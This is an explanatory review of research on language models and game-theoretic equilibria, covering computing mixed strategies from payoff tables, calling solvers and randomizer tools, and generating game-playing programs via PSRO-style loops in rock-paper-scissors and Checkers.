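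The workflow also can't find mixed equilibria, so it is no help in matching pennies.

### Anonymous tables

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, without tools. The two-player zero-sum payoff tables were randomly generated and had no names or stories, so recall couldn't help. Payoffs were whole numbers from −9 to 9. The model had to answer with only a data structure containing a mixed strategy for each player, so it couldn't write out any working.

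An answer counted as a success if its exploitability, divided by twice the payoff range, was below 0.10. The model answered each table four times, and only the best answer counted. This is a lenient test. An answer can pass even if the players' possible gains from changing strategy add up to almost a fifth of the payoff range. In ordinary matching pennies, for example, an answer in which both players choose Heads 59% of the time would pass.

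The table shows success rates in percent, on 50 games of each size. For the trained models, they are averages over three training runs.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 34 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Untrained, with three solved examples | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Equal probabilities | 18 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Pure maximin | 72 | 74 | 38 | 28 | 10 |
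| Trained on solver answers, best of four | 100 | 97 | 78 | 61 | 32 |
| Trained on solver answers, one sample | 100 | 84 | 49 | 33 | 12 |
| Trained on exploitability, best of four | 85 | 66 | 50 | 37 | 18 |
| Trained on exploitability, one sample | 77 | 50 | 31 | 21 | 7 |
| Linear programming | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The same untrained model was perfect on textbook games, but on random tables it did much worse than pure maximin, a rule that ignores mixed strategies and has each player pick the single action with the best worst case. Only about 4% of random 5×5 tables have a pure equilibrium (the probability for an n×n table without ties is $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$). The rule still passes on 28% of random 5×5 tables, mainly because the threshold is loose.

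Solved examples lowered the success rate on 2×2 tables from 34% to 10%, although they usually help LLMs. Nie and colleagues suspect the model matched the pattern of the examples instead of calculating, but they didn't test this directly.

The answer format probably accounts for some of the failures. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time and solved almost nothing, and the researchers don't treat its score as a measure of reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer without writing out the steps, and it might do better if it could.

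### Training a model to do the calculation

Nie and colleagues then trained the model in two ways, both using only new 2×2 and 3×3 tables. In the first, a linear program solved each table and the model learned to reproduce the answer. In the second, which they call VERGE, the model received no correct answers. It proposed eight pairs of strategies for each table, a program computed each pair's exploitability, and training made the less exploitable pairs more likely.

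VERGE can do without a solver because checking an equilibrium is much easier than finding one. If $A$ holds Row's payoffs, Row plays $p$ and Column plays $q$, the players' current payoffs cancel out and exploitability before scaling is

$$\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^{\top}A)_j.$$

Exploitability is the most Row could earn against $q$, minus the least Column could hold Row to against $p$. If no payoff changes by more than δ, each term changes by at most δ, so the exploitability of a given answer changes by at most 2δ. But the same small change in payoffs can make a solver return a completely different strategy when several are nearly tied. For example, the equilibrium of matching pennies is half and half for any positive stakes, but at zero stakes every strategy is an equilibrium and a solver may return pure Heads.

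Nie and colleagues prove that an alternative, having the model play against itself and rewarding the winner, fails if training scores the same answer in both roles and pools the scores. An answer that earns $r$ as Row earns $-r$ as Column, so the two updates cancel exactly and the model learns nothing about the game.

Both kinds of training carried over to larger tables. At 5×5, success rose from 2% to 61% with training on solver answers and to 37% with training on the exploitability reward. The 37% is an average of three runs that scored 58%, 40% and 14%, and the worst run scored below pure maximin.

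The single-sample scores are a fairer comparison with maximin, which also gives one answer. On these scores, the model trained on solver answers is only slightly ahead, with 33% against 28% at 5×5 and 12% against 10% at 7×7. Most of its lead comes from having four tries. A user could pick the best of four answers by computing their exploitability, but a user able to run that code could run the linear program instead.

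The exploitability reward's stability didn't give VERGE a reliable advantage either. On 8×8 tables with payoffs drawn from a normal distribution, one VERGE run solved 83% and the model trained on solver answers solved 50%. In a repeat with 100 games and three training runs, VERGE averaged 36%, with a standard deviation of 29 points, and training on solver answers averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 2. At 20×20, assigning equal probability to every action passed every time, because this is close to an equilibrium in very large random games. The model trained on solver answers passed 37% of the time, and VERGE never produced a valid answer.

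### Why the trained models fail at size 12

With ordinary whole-number payoffs, both trained models solved only 1% to 4% of 12×12 tables in the main tests, although the paper's introduction gives 7%. Nie and colleagues ran several experiments to find out why the success rate was so low.

Prompt length alone doesn't explain the failures on larger games. When irrelevant text was added to 3×3 games until the prompts were as long as those for 12×12 games, success was still 83%.

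They also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding actions that no rational player would use. The same trick works on a smaller table, where the numbers are Row's payoffs and Column wants them low:

| | Left | Right | New column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| New row | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The new row is worse for Row than Top or Bottom whatever Column does, so Row never plays it. Once that row is gone, the new column is worse for Column than Left or Right. This leaves the original 2×2 game, with the same equilibrium.

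The model trained on solver answers solved 95% of the 3×3 games hidden in this way, and VERGE solved 90%. When the researchers put the same 3×3 block in the corner of a table with random payoffs everywhere else, the success rates fell to 6% and 2%. The models can therefore write out two lists of twelve probabilities, but they usually fail when many of the actions matter.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the models understand dominance. The added payoffs lie outside the range of the original ones, so a model could succeed by ignoring rows and columns with extreme numbers. The researchers also divide exploitability by the payoff range, which the added payoffs widen, so the threshold is easier to meet. But the untrained model failed on nearly all the hidden games, so training taught the model something.

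Training on larger tables, of sizes 3 to 5, raised the share of 7×7 tables the model solved from 32% to 62%, but none of its answers to 12×12 tables were valid. Training with written working raised the share of valid 12×12 answers to 93%, but the model solved only 4% of those tables.

### Larger models without tools

These results come from one small model, but size isn't the only factor. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models from 2024 play 48 games with random payoffs and neutral action labels, each against a copy of itself for 50 rounds. Action frequencies came close to an equilibrium in 42% of games for Qwen2.5-72B, 17% for Qwen2.5-32B, 8% for Llama-3-8B and none for Llama-3-70B. The test measures play instead of stated answers, so a model that computed the equilibrium but didn't follow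 it would fail.

Newer models usually recognize which method applies. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), Qwen3.8 27B played asymmetric matching pennies, and its reasoning mentioned Nash in 99% of 2,880 replies and mixed strategies in 91%. A model can still name the method and get the probabilities wrong. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports that LLMs worked out the correct mixed strategy in a game of this type but then failed to play it. When the researchers presented nearly the same game as a business decision, the models were far less likely to look for a game-theoretic solution, even though they could calculate one.

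The best evidence on frontier models comes from games in which they choose moves. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator of new two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden cards, so the models couldn't have memorized the solutions. The models received a written rulebook, what they could observe and a list of legal moves, but no solver. The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games exactly and had ten models play against the equilibrium. The five frontier models broke even, losing 0.004 chips per deal with a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a chip, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips. GPT-6 Astra played a best response to the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions.

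Breaking even against an equilibrium strategy is easier than playing one. In the first section's pennies game, Row could play Top 95% of the time and lose nothing until Column changed strategy in response. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore also estimated how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the models' recorded moves. Against the top models, an opponent could gain about 0.06 chips per deal, assuming those models play the equilibrium wherever their moves weren't recorded. The top models thus played unfamiliar games well, and memorized solutions can't explain this, though the researchers acknowledge that general knowledge of poker may still help.

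Full-scale poker was harder. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) cites a benchmark on which GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost about 16 big blinds per 100 hands against an approximate equilibrium strategy. A big blind is the larger forced bet in a hand.

None of these tests had a frontier model compute the equilibrium of an anonymous payoff table, so they don't replace the figures of 34%, 18% and 2%. A frontier reasoning model would probably do far better than Qwen3.5-9B on small tables, but its answers would still not be guaranteed to be correct.

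### Letting the model call a solver

ToolPoker, the agent from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, shows how much a solver helps a weak model, in this case the small and dated Qwen2.5-7B. At each decision, the model starts to reason, then sends the situation to a solver, which returns the recommended action and supporting figures, such as the model's chance of winning the hand. The model then finishes its reasoning and acts. A single call returns everything because chains of calls to separate tools made training unstable.

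The model learned this in two stages. It first imitated about 5,000 examples of expert-style reasoning with solver calls inserted. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for choosing the solver's action, following the required format and making solver calls that ran. Agents trained with only one stage did worse.

The researchers also trained the same model without a solver to call. It first learned to imitate expert reasoning, then received rewards based on regrets a CFR solver had computed. The table gives the chips won or lost over 100 games against equilibrium-based opponents, CFR+ in Leduc Hold'em (played with a six-card deck) and DeepCFR in Limit Texas Hold'em.

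| Player | Solver during play | Leduc | Limit Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | −68.5 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with solver rewards | No | −34 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | −25 | −57.5 |
| o4-mini | No | −8 | −117 |
| ToolPoker (Qwen2.5-7B) | Yes | −3 | −5 |

Training on the solver's output closed half the gap in Leduc and less than a third in Limit Texas, while calling the solver closed nearly all of it in both games, despite occasional faulty calls. A single game of Leduc can be worth up to 14 chips, so a difference as small as −3 versus −8 over 100 games means little. ToolPoker's lead over o4-mini in Limit Texas is much larger.

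The solver also corrected the models' factual errors. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although the hand wins about 60% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini rated factual accuracy in Limit Texas on a scale from 0 to 2, giving 1.12 to the model trained without solver calls and 1.92 to ToolPoker.

ToolPoker queries a ready-made poker solver, but for a payoff table a model can write the solver itself. The linear program from the first section takes a few lines of Python, where `R` holds Row's payoffs in a zero-sum game:

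```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import linprog

def maximin(R):
    m, n = R.shape
    result = linprog(
        c=np.r_[np.zeros(m), -1],                        # maximize t
        A_ub=np.c_[-R.T, np.ones(n)], b_ub=np.zeros(n),  # t <= every column
        A_eq=[np.r_[np.ones(m), 0]], b_eq=[1],           # probabilities sum to 1
        bounds=[(0, None)] * m + [(None, None)])
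    return result.x[:m]

x, y = maximin(R), maximin(-R.T)
exploitability = (R @ y).max() - (x @ R).min()
```

The main risk is that the model picks the wrong method. The pennies game in the first section isn't zero-sum, but this code runs on Row's payoffs without an error. It returns Top 25% of the time and Left 25%, but in equilibrium Row plays Top 50% of the time. Column could gain 0.375 by always playing Left. The last line still reports zero because it assumes that Column's payoffs are the negative of Row's, so a correct check has to use both players' payoffs.

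### When to use a solver

For a two-player zero-sum table, there is little reason to rely on the model's own arithmetic. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) timed solvers on random 6×6 tables, and the Python package Nashpy took 0.0016 seconds per table on a laptop, less time than an LLM takes to write a sentence. The case for a solver is even stronger when the equilibrium is mixed, the table has more than a few actions, or a program needs thousands of equilibria, as PSRO might.

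Solvers occasionally fail. In the same tests, Nashpy failed on some degenerate tables, and so did SciPy, which the code above uses. The linear program for a zero-sum game always has a solution, so the code can try another solver if one fails. Having the code read the payoffs from a file is also safer than having the model retype them, since a 12×12 table has 144 entries and one wrong digit can change the answer.

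Asking the model for an equilibrium is reasonable when the table is small and has a pure equilibrium, because a reader can check the answer by looking along one row and one column. The model is also needed to determine whether the game is zero-sum and which algorithm applies.

Solvers have less of an advantage in games with three or more players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes a choice between exact algorithms that can't handle large games and scalable ones that may not converge. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that most of Gambit's algorithms were inapplicable or ineffective on a reduced version of three-player Kuhn poker, though Gambit still found a good approximate equilibrium. A language model's proposed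 equilibrium may be worth trying in such games, because code can compute its exploitability from the payoff table, just as it can for a solver's answer.

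## Choosing and carrying out a mixed strategy

To play a mixed equilibrium, an agent has to select the right probabilities and then make choices that follow them. Language models often fail at both steps, and each failure needs a different remedy.

Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that Mistral v0.3, a small open model, had trouble both choosing the right probabilities and following them. For ordinary matching pennies, the model correctly answered that each player should choose Heads half the time. But when asked to play, it chose Heads in 77.9% of 1,000 games, and in 81.6% when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. Asking for the choice as Python code fixed this, because the model wrote a fair coin toss. It still wrote a fair coin toss when the opponent's prize for matching on Heads rose from 1 to 7, although it should then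 have chosen Heads only a fifth of the time.

### Models follow their own prize

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster tested the two steps separately on six models from 2026, none of which is among the strongest available. Three have downloadable weights (Qwen3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

The game is the pennies game with an adjustable prize. Row gets k times a base prize when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and every other prize is one or two times the base. Foster used k = 2, 4 and 8, and k = 4 gives the table in the first section. At equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time in all three games, and Column plays Left with probability 1/k.

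Each decision took place in a new conversation, and the prompt described a one-time choice without mentioning equilibrium or randomness. Each prompt labeled the actions with letters and had twelve versions, which combined three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both listing orders. At each of three base prizes, the open models answered each version 40 times and the commercial models 10 times.

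When the models could reason before answering, all six favored the action that offered them the larger prize. At k = 8, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. Similarly, 96% of people chose Top in a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoff ratios. As the first section showed, a Row player this predictable earns much less once Column switches to always playing Right.

Foster also read 68 replies from the games with k = 4 and k = 8. In all 28 of their replies, Gemma and Qwen worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on one action. Haiku did the same in 17 of its 20 replies and got the mix wrong or left it unfinished in the other three. In some replies for Column, the model picked Right because it has the larger weight in the mix. In others, it noted that both actions earn the same and picked Left because Left raises the players' joint earnings. In one reply,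 Gemma described equilibrium play as flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

This reasoning is partly right, since in a single choice either action has the same expected payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix. But other conversations with the same model usually end in the same choice. For 65 of its 72 Row prompts at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies, so an opponent who has seen a few replies can predict the next.

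In other replies, the models guessed at the opponent's behaviour. Qwen, in most of its sampled replies as Row, assumed that Column was equally likely to pick either action, which at k = 8 makes Top worth 4.5 times the base prize and Bottom only 1.5 times. When Gemini was Row, it usually expected Column to play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, but as Column it expected Row to go for the big prize and played Right.

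### When an average looks like mixing

At k = 2, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action half the time, and all six models averaged close to 50%. But as Row, Gemma chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, Qwen in 1,432, Nemotron in 1,438, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360. Half the prompts list Top first, so the average is close to one half even though almost every choice can be predicted from the order of the actions.

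The same explanation applies to Nemotron's play as Column at k = 4 and k = 8. It played Left about 47% of the time because it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its Column replies. The letters used to label actions also affect choices, especially when models answer without reasoning. In that mode, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its label was Z than when it was W.

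Frequencies can also mislead in repeated games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had models play ordinary matching pennies against copies of themselves for 50 rounds. At temperature zero, where a model always produces its most likely text, both copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between Heads and Tails in step. Each played Heads exactly half the time, yet one won all 50 rounds. In the 12 of their 48 random games whose only equilibrium is mixed, none of their four models came near it, even judged by frequencies alone.

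### Following prescribed probabilities

Foster's second task removes the game, so the model only has to carry out a mixed strategy. The prompt tells it to choose one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. The nine probabilities range from 1% to 99%.

With reasoning, Qwen, Gemma, Haiku and Gemini picked the more likely letter every time the probabilities were unequal. Luna picked the less likely one in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Across the nine probabilities, the models' average gaps between requested and actual frequencies ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A player who always picked the more likely letter, and split evenly at 50%, would have an average gap of 15.4 points, so the models did no better than if they had ignored the exact probabilities. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average gap from 9.1 to 18.4 points.

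When the prompt asked for a "1" 49% of the time, the eight models in *Failure to Mix* (2025) answered "0" almost every time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it answered 70% and 30%. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it for biased coins.

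A model could in principle correct itself if it saw its past choices, so Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of the earlier ones. At a target of 50%, five of the six models moved to between 49% and 55%, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch in half. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, a split that a fair coin would produce in about 12. An opponent who saw one move could therefore predict the next correctly more than half the time.

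When the target probability for a named letter was one third, Gemma and Qwen seemed to fill a quota rather than draw independently. Gemma chose the letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences and Qwen did so in 41, while independent draws would give that count in about 12. When the target probabilities were unequal, the other four models almost always chose the likelier letter.

Asking for several answers at once has the same drawback. In *Failure to Mix*, when models gave two answers, the first was as one-sided as before and the second compensated for it. With ten answers and a target of 15%, most tested models produced exactly one "1" far too often, so picking one of the ten at random doesn't give the right probabilities either.

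In an actual game, a player's moves can also form patterns because they depend on the result of the last round. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), six models played a version of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibrium is to play Rock a quarter of the time, Paper half the time and Scissors a quarter of the time. In 63 of 126 runs, the model's next move depended significantly on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people.

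### Why temperature doesn't help

LLMs produce text by drawing each token (a word or part of one) from a probability distribution, so they might seem to have all the randomness they need. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how spread out that distribution is. Suppose the answer is a single token, A or B, and the model gives them the scores $z_A$ and $z_B$. Then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}, \qquad \text{so a probability } q \text{ requires} \qquad T = \frac{z_A - z_B}{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

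Jang and colleagues measured score gaps of 14 or more on some of their targets. With a gap of 14, a 70/30 split requires a temperature of about 16.5. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2, and at that temperature B would still appear only about once in 1,100 answers. No finite temperature produces an even split unless the two scores are already equal.

In *Failure to Mix*, raising the temperature to 2 had essentially no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama-3 answered heads in all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. It answered tails only at 1.5, and very rarely.

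A higher temperature also pushes choices towards an even split, whatever the equilibrium is. As Column at k = 8, Gemma should play Left 12.5% of the time. When it answered without reasoning, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 moved its share of Left from 28.1% to 31.7%, further from the target. At a temperature of 2, 13% of its replies were unusable. Qwen did get closer to the prescribed probabilities, with its average error falling from 17.6 points at a temperature of 0.25 to 9.1 at 1, but its choices still differed significantly from most of the targets. When a model reasons first, it has usually settled on an answer before the final token, so temperature can do little to change it.

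### Effects of training

A base model has learned only to predict text. Further training to follow instructions and behave well seems to make it less random. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base Llama-3.1 with four versions that had further training. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent knew the model's probabilities for its next move and played the best reply. Per hundred games, losses exceeded wins by 15 for the 70B base model and by 21 to 50 for the trained versions. In a hiding game with seven places, a perfectly random hider's wins would exceed its losses by 71 per hundred games. The margin was 51 for the base model and between 6 and −38 for the trained versions.

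Jang and colleagues also found, in small models from three families, that instruction-trained models matched target distributions less closely than base models did. They measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. It averaged 0.19 to 0.20 for the base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for the instruction-trained ones. In OLMo-2, whose developers publish every training stage, the error rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code did not raise the error in Qwen2.5. Switching to a base model does not solve the problem, because all three base models failed on both of the targets that had five options with unequal probabilities.

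Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined models' internal states to find what suppresses equilibrium play. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, where the equilibrium is for both players to defect and no mixing is necessary. They converted the models' intermediate states into probabilities for the next word. In the first three quarters of Llama-3-8B's layers, "Defect" was more probable than "Cooperate". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, and the last layer cut it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, the final probability of "Cooperate" was 82%. By changing the strength of a single direction in one layer of the smaller model, they could move its probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 92.5%.

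The late rise disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square, so the original action names seem to trigger it. This mechanism probably doesn't explain the failure to mix, because adjusting the same direction did not reliably control the choice in matching pennies. Further training also weakened the pull towards cooperation, which was stronger in the base model, but it makes randomizing worse. When the researchers repeated the extraction on new prompts, they got a different direction that had little effect on the choice, so results based on the original direction need some caution.

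### Giving the model a randomizer

Foster also gave the models an optional tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, which they could use as they liked. In the task with prescribed probabilities, all six models called it in at least 99% of decisions, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Perfect randomizing would produce errors of 1.3 to 2.5 points by chance alone, so the tool essentially solves the second step.

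In the game, the models also had to decide whether to randomize and with what probabilities. The table shows their play with reasoning at k = 8, first without the tool and then with it.

| Model | Called the tool | Top as Row (equilibrium 50%) | Left as Column (equilibrium 12.5%) | Opponent's gain, all games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95.0 → 55.0 | 16.7 → 10.6 | 25.8% → −1.5% |
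| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 97.5 → 58.3 | 23.1 → 15.6 | 23.6% → 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56% | 99.4 → 73.7 | 1.6 → 8.5 | 21.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98.9 → 78.1 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 15.9% → 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 99.7 → 99.0 | 14.7 → 9.0 | 24.1% → 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 93% | 96.9 → 52.8 | 46.9 → 30.6 | 56.2% → 13.7% |

The last column shows how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could earn by studying half of a model's replies to a prompt and then playing against the other half. It covers both roles and all three values of k. When the models had the tool, the opponent still gained about 4% to 14% against four of the six. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although it could be as high as 9% against Luna.

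Gemma called the random-number tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, where nothing favours either action, but in 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, where it favoured the larger prize. Nemotron called the tool almost every time but used the wrong probabilities as Column. A source of random numbers can't correct either failure, because in both cases the model chose the wrong mix.

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, reached a similar conclusion using a game in which two players race seven horses of different speeds and uniformly random play is an equilibrium. The system suggested a random horse each round, so the models only had to accept it. The weaker models ignored the suggestions. The stronger ones followed them mainly when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium. This evidence is weaker than Foster's because each pair of models played ten tournaments.

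### Which remedy to use

If the right mix is known, Foster recommends prescribing it and supplying the randomizer. For a game with a payoff table, a solver can compute the mix and ordinary code can draw an action from it. The LLM then only has to carry out that action, so its reasoning can't override the random choice.

If the model has to choose the mix, it can state its probabilities and let code draw the action. Jang and colleagues found that stated distributions missed the target by 0.03 on average, while every method that had GPT-4o pick one answer at a time missed by at least 0.43. But the prompts gave the target, so the model mostly had to repeat it. When it had to estimate how people answered real survey questions, the error was 0.22.

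If no tool is available, the model can generate its own randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) told models to write a random string and compute the choice from it, for example by adding up the characters' numeric codes and taking a remainder. Suppose each code is even 60% of the time, independently of the others. The sum of five codes is then even with a probability within 0.02 percentage points of 50%, because the biases largely cancel. Real strings are less independent, but the method still cut the error on uneven two-way choices by 85% to 98% in five models from 2024 and 2025. Asking for a single random number works much less well, since GPT-4o picks 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a number from 1 to 100. The string method needs a temperature above zero, or the model will write the same string every time.

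Stating the probabilities also lets someone check them before play begins. For example, Nemotron's 30.6% probability of Left at k = 8 would let Row earn 3.14 times the base prize by always playing Top, compared with 1.875 times at equilibrium. Row would earn this extra 68% even if a perfect randomizer carried out Nemotron's mix.

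## Proposing new strategies as best responses

Many games have too many strategies to list in a payoff table. This is true even of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where players can react to earlier rounds. A strategy for three rounds needs one move for the first round, one for each of the opponent's three possible first moves, and one for each of the opponent's nine possible sequences of moves over the first two rounds. That makes 13 choices among three moves, or 3¹³ = 1,594,323 strategies. For 1,000 rounds, the number of strategies has about 10⁴⁷⁶ digits.

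PSRO handles this by adding one strategy at a time, and the oracle that finds it is usually a neural network. An LLM can do the same job by writing a program. A page of Python can specify a move for every possible history, and the payoffs come from running the program, so they don't depend on the LLM's estimates. Gemp and colleagues used instructions instead of programs in a similar search for new tones of voice in negotiations.

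### First attempt: Checkers

*Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies* (Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method as LLM-PSRO and tested it on Checkers with CodeLlama-7B, a small and now very dated model. Each run began with three programs that the LLM wrote without targeting a particular opponent. In every round, each pair of programs played 1,000 games, and fictitious play was used to compute an approximate equilibrium mix of the programs from the results.

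The system then built a "Mixture Bot", which picks one of the existing programs at the start of each game according to the equilibrium probabilities. Several times per round, the LLM received the Mixture Bot's full code and had to write a program to beat it. Each candidate played 1,000 games against the Mixture Bot, and the one with the best win rate joined the population.

After five rounds, the three original programs held about a quarter of the equilibrium weight, averaged over 20 runs. They were three of the eight programs in the population, so Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the newer programs were better. This is weak evidence of playing strength. Each new program was added because it did best against the current mix, and that selection by itself tends to shift weight away from older programs. The programs also faced no outside opponent, so they may have become good at beating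 each other without becoming good at Checkers.

### How Code-Space Response Oracles works

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (CSRO), added a refinement stage and tested the results against outside opponents. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to write the programs. CSRO covers two-player symmetric zero-sum games, so both players can share one population of programs. It follows the PSRO loop from the first section, starting with a single program.

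1. All programs play each other to fill the payoff table.
2. A solver computes each program's equilibrium weight.
3. The system writes a prompt with the rules of the game, the interface that a program must follow, and the opponents in the equilibrium mix. The prompt shows their source code or a summary by an LLM.
4. The LLM writes a new program meant to beat the mix.
5. The new program plays against the mix, which gives its average payoff.
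6. The LLM may revise the program in light of that payoff.
7. The program joins the population, and the loop returns to step 1.

The experiments ran for 20 iterations, and the final strategy is the equilibrium mix of all the programs. The prompt may become too long as the population grows, so some versions included only the five opponents with the most weight ("top five"), and others included only those above a minimum weight.

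A good response to a mix of programs often has to identify which one it is facing. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be a bot that always plays Rock or a bot that plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move. The new program can open with Paper twice. In the second round, the Rock bot plays Rock and the other plays Scissors, so the new program can identify its opponent and predict every later move. It wins at least 998 of 1,000 rounds against either bot.

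Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of carrying out step 6. ZeroShot skips it and keeps the first program. LinearRefinement asks for a revision if the program loses to the mix on average, and continues until it at least breaks even or has used up ten revisions. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search system, keeps several groups of programs, has the LLM modify promising ones in parallel, and favours those that earn more against the mix. (Researchers have also applied evolutionary search to the solvers themselves, as in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026).)

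LinearRefinement's stopping rule requires much less than a best response. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the equilibrium mix earns 0 against itself, and every program in it also earns 0 against the mix. That is enough to meet the rule, so an exact copy of one of those programs would pass. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, keeps searching for higher payoffs.

### Three scores

Nobody can compute true exploitability when there are too many strategies to search, so Hennes and colleagues measured performance against a fixed population $P$ of test bots. Writing $u(\pi, \pi')$ for what strategy $\pi$ earns against $\pi'$, the three scores are

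$$\text{population return} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{\pi' \in P} u(\pi, \pi'), \qquad \text{population exploitability} = -\min_{\pi' \in P} u(\pi, \pi'),$$

$$\text{aggregate score} = \text{population return} - \text{population exploitability}.$$

Population return is the average result against the bots, and population exploitability is the loss to the most damaging bot. The aggregate score is the return minus the exploitability. Suppose a strategy beats 42 bots by 300 points each and loses to one by 400. Its population return is about 284 and its exploitability is 400, so its aggregate score is about −116.

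Population exploitability can badly underestimate a strategy's true exploitability, because the opponent that would win the most against that strategy may not be among the test bots. In a symmetric zero-sum game, exploitability as defined in the first section, with both players using $\pi$, is twice the most that any opponent could win from $\pi$. It is therefore at least twice the population exploitability, and only the largest possible loss limits how high it can be.

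### Rock-paper-scissors against 43 bots

The first test used 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written bots from two international programming competitions, whose results appeared in 2000. The bots range from one that always plays Rock to competition winners that track many patterns at once. The score for each match is wins minus losses.

| Method | Population return | Population exploitability | Aggregate score |
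| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSRO, AlphaEvolve, summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement, code of top five | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| CSRO, LinearRefinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot, code | 166.6 | 220.9 | −54.3 |
| CSRO, ZeroShot, no opponent information | 135.3 | 614.2 | −478.9 |
| LLM agent, Gemma 3 27B | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
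| LLM agent, Chinchilla 70B | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Contextual regret minimization | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Q-learning | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| PSRO with deep reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

The LLM agents choose each move without writing a program. The model reads the history of moves as text and predicts the opponent's next move, and the agent plays whatever beats it. Both LLM agents scored higher in aggregate than every CSRO version, although Gemma's lead over the best one is well within the noise. Chinchilla, a model from 2022, did best of all. Contextual regret minimization, which learns by self-play, also beat CSRO in aggregate and had lower population exploitability.

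CSRO requires far fewer model calls than an LLM agent. The agent needs 1,000 calls per match, while CSRO with LinearRefinement needs at most 11 per iteration, or 220 for the whole run, plus any calls for summaries. The resulting programs can then play any number of matches without the LLM.

Picking each move at random with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy for this game, and it takes one line of code. It would score about zero on all three measures, apart from noise. None of the CSRO versions was as hard to exploit, so the results mostly measure how well a strategy wins against weak bots without exposing itself to strong ones. PSRO with deep reinforcement learning did far worse than random play, so it is an easy baseline to beat.

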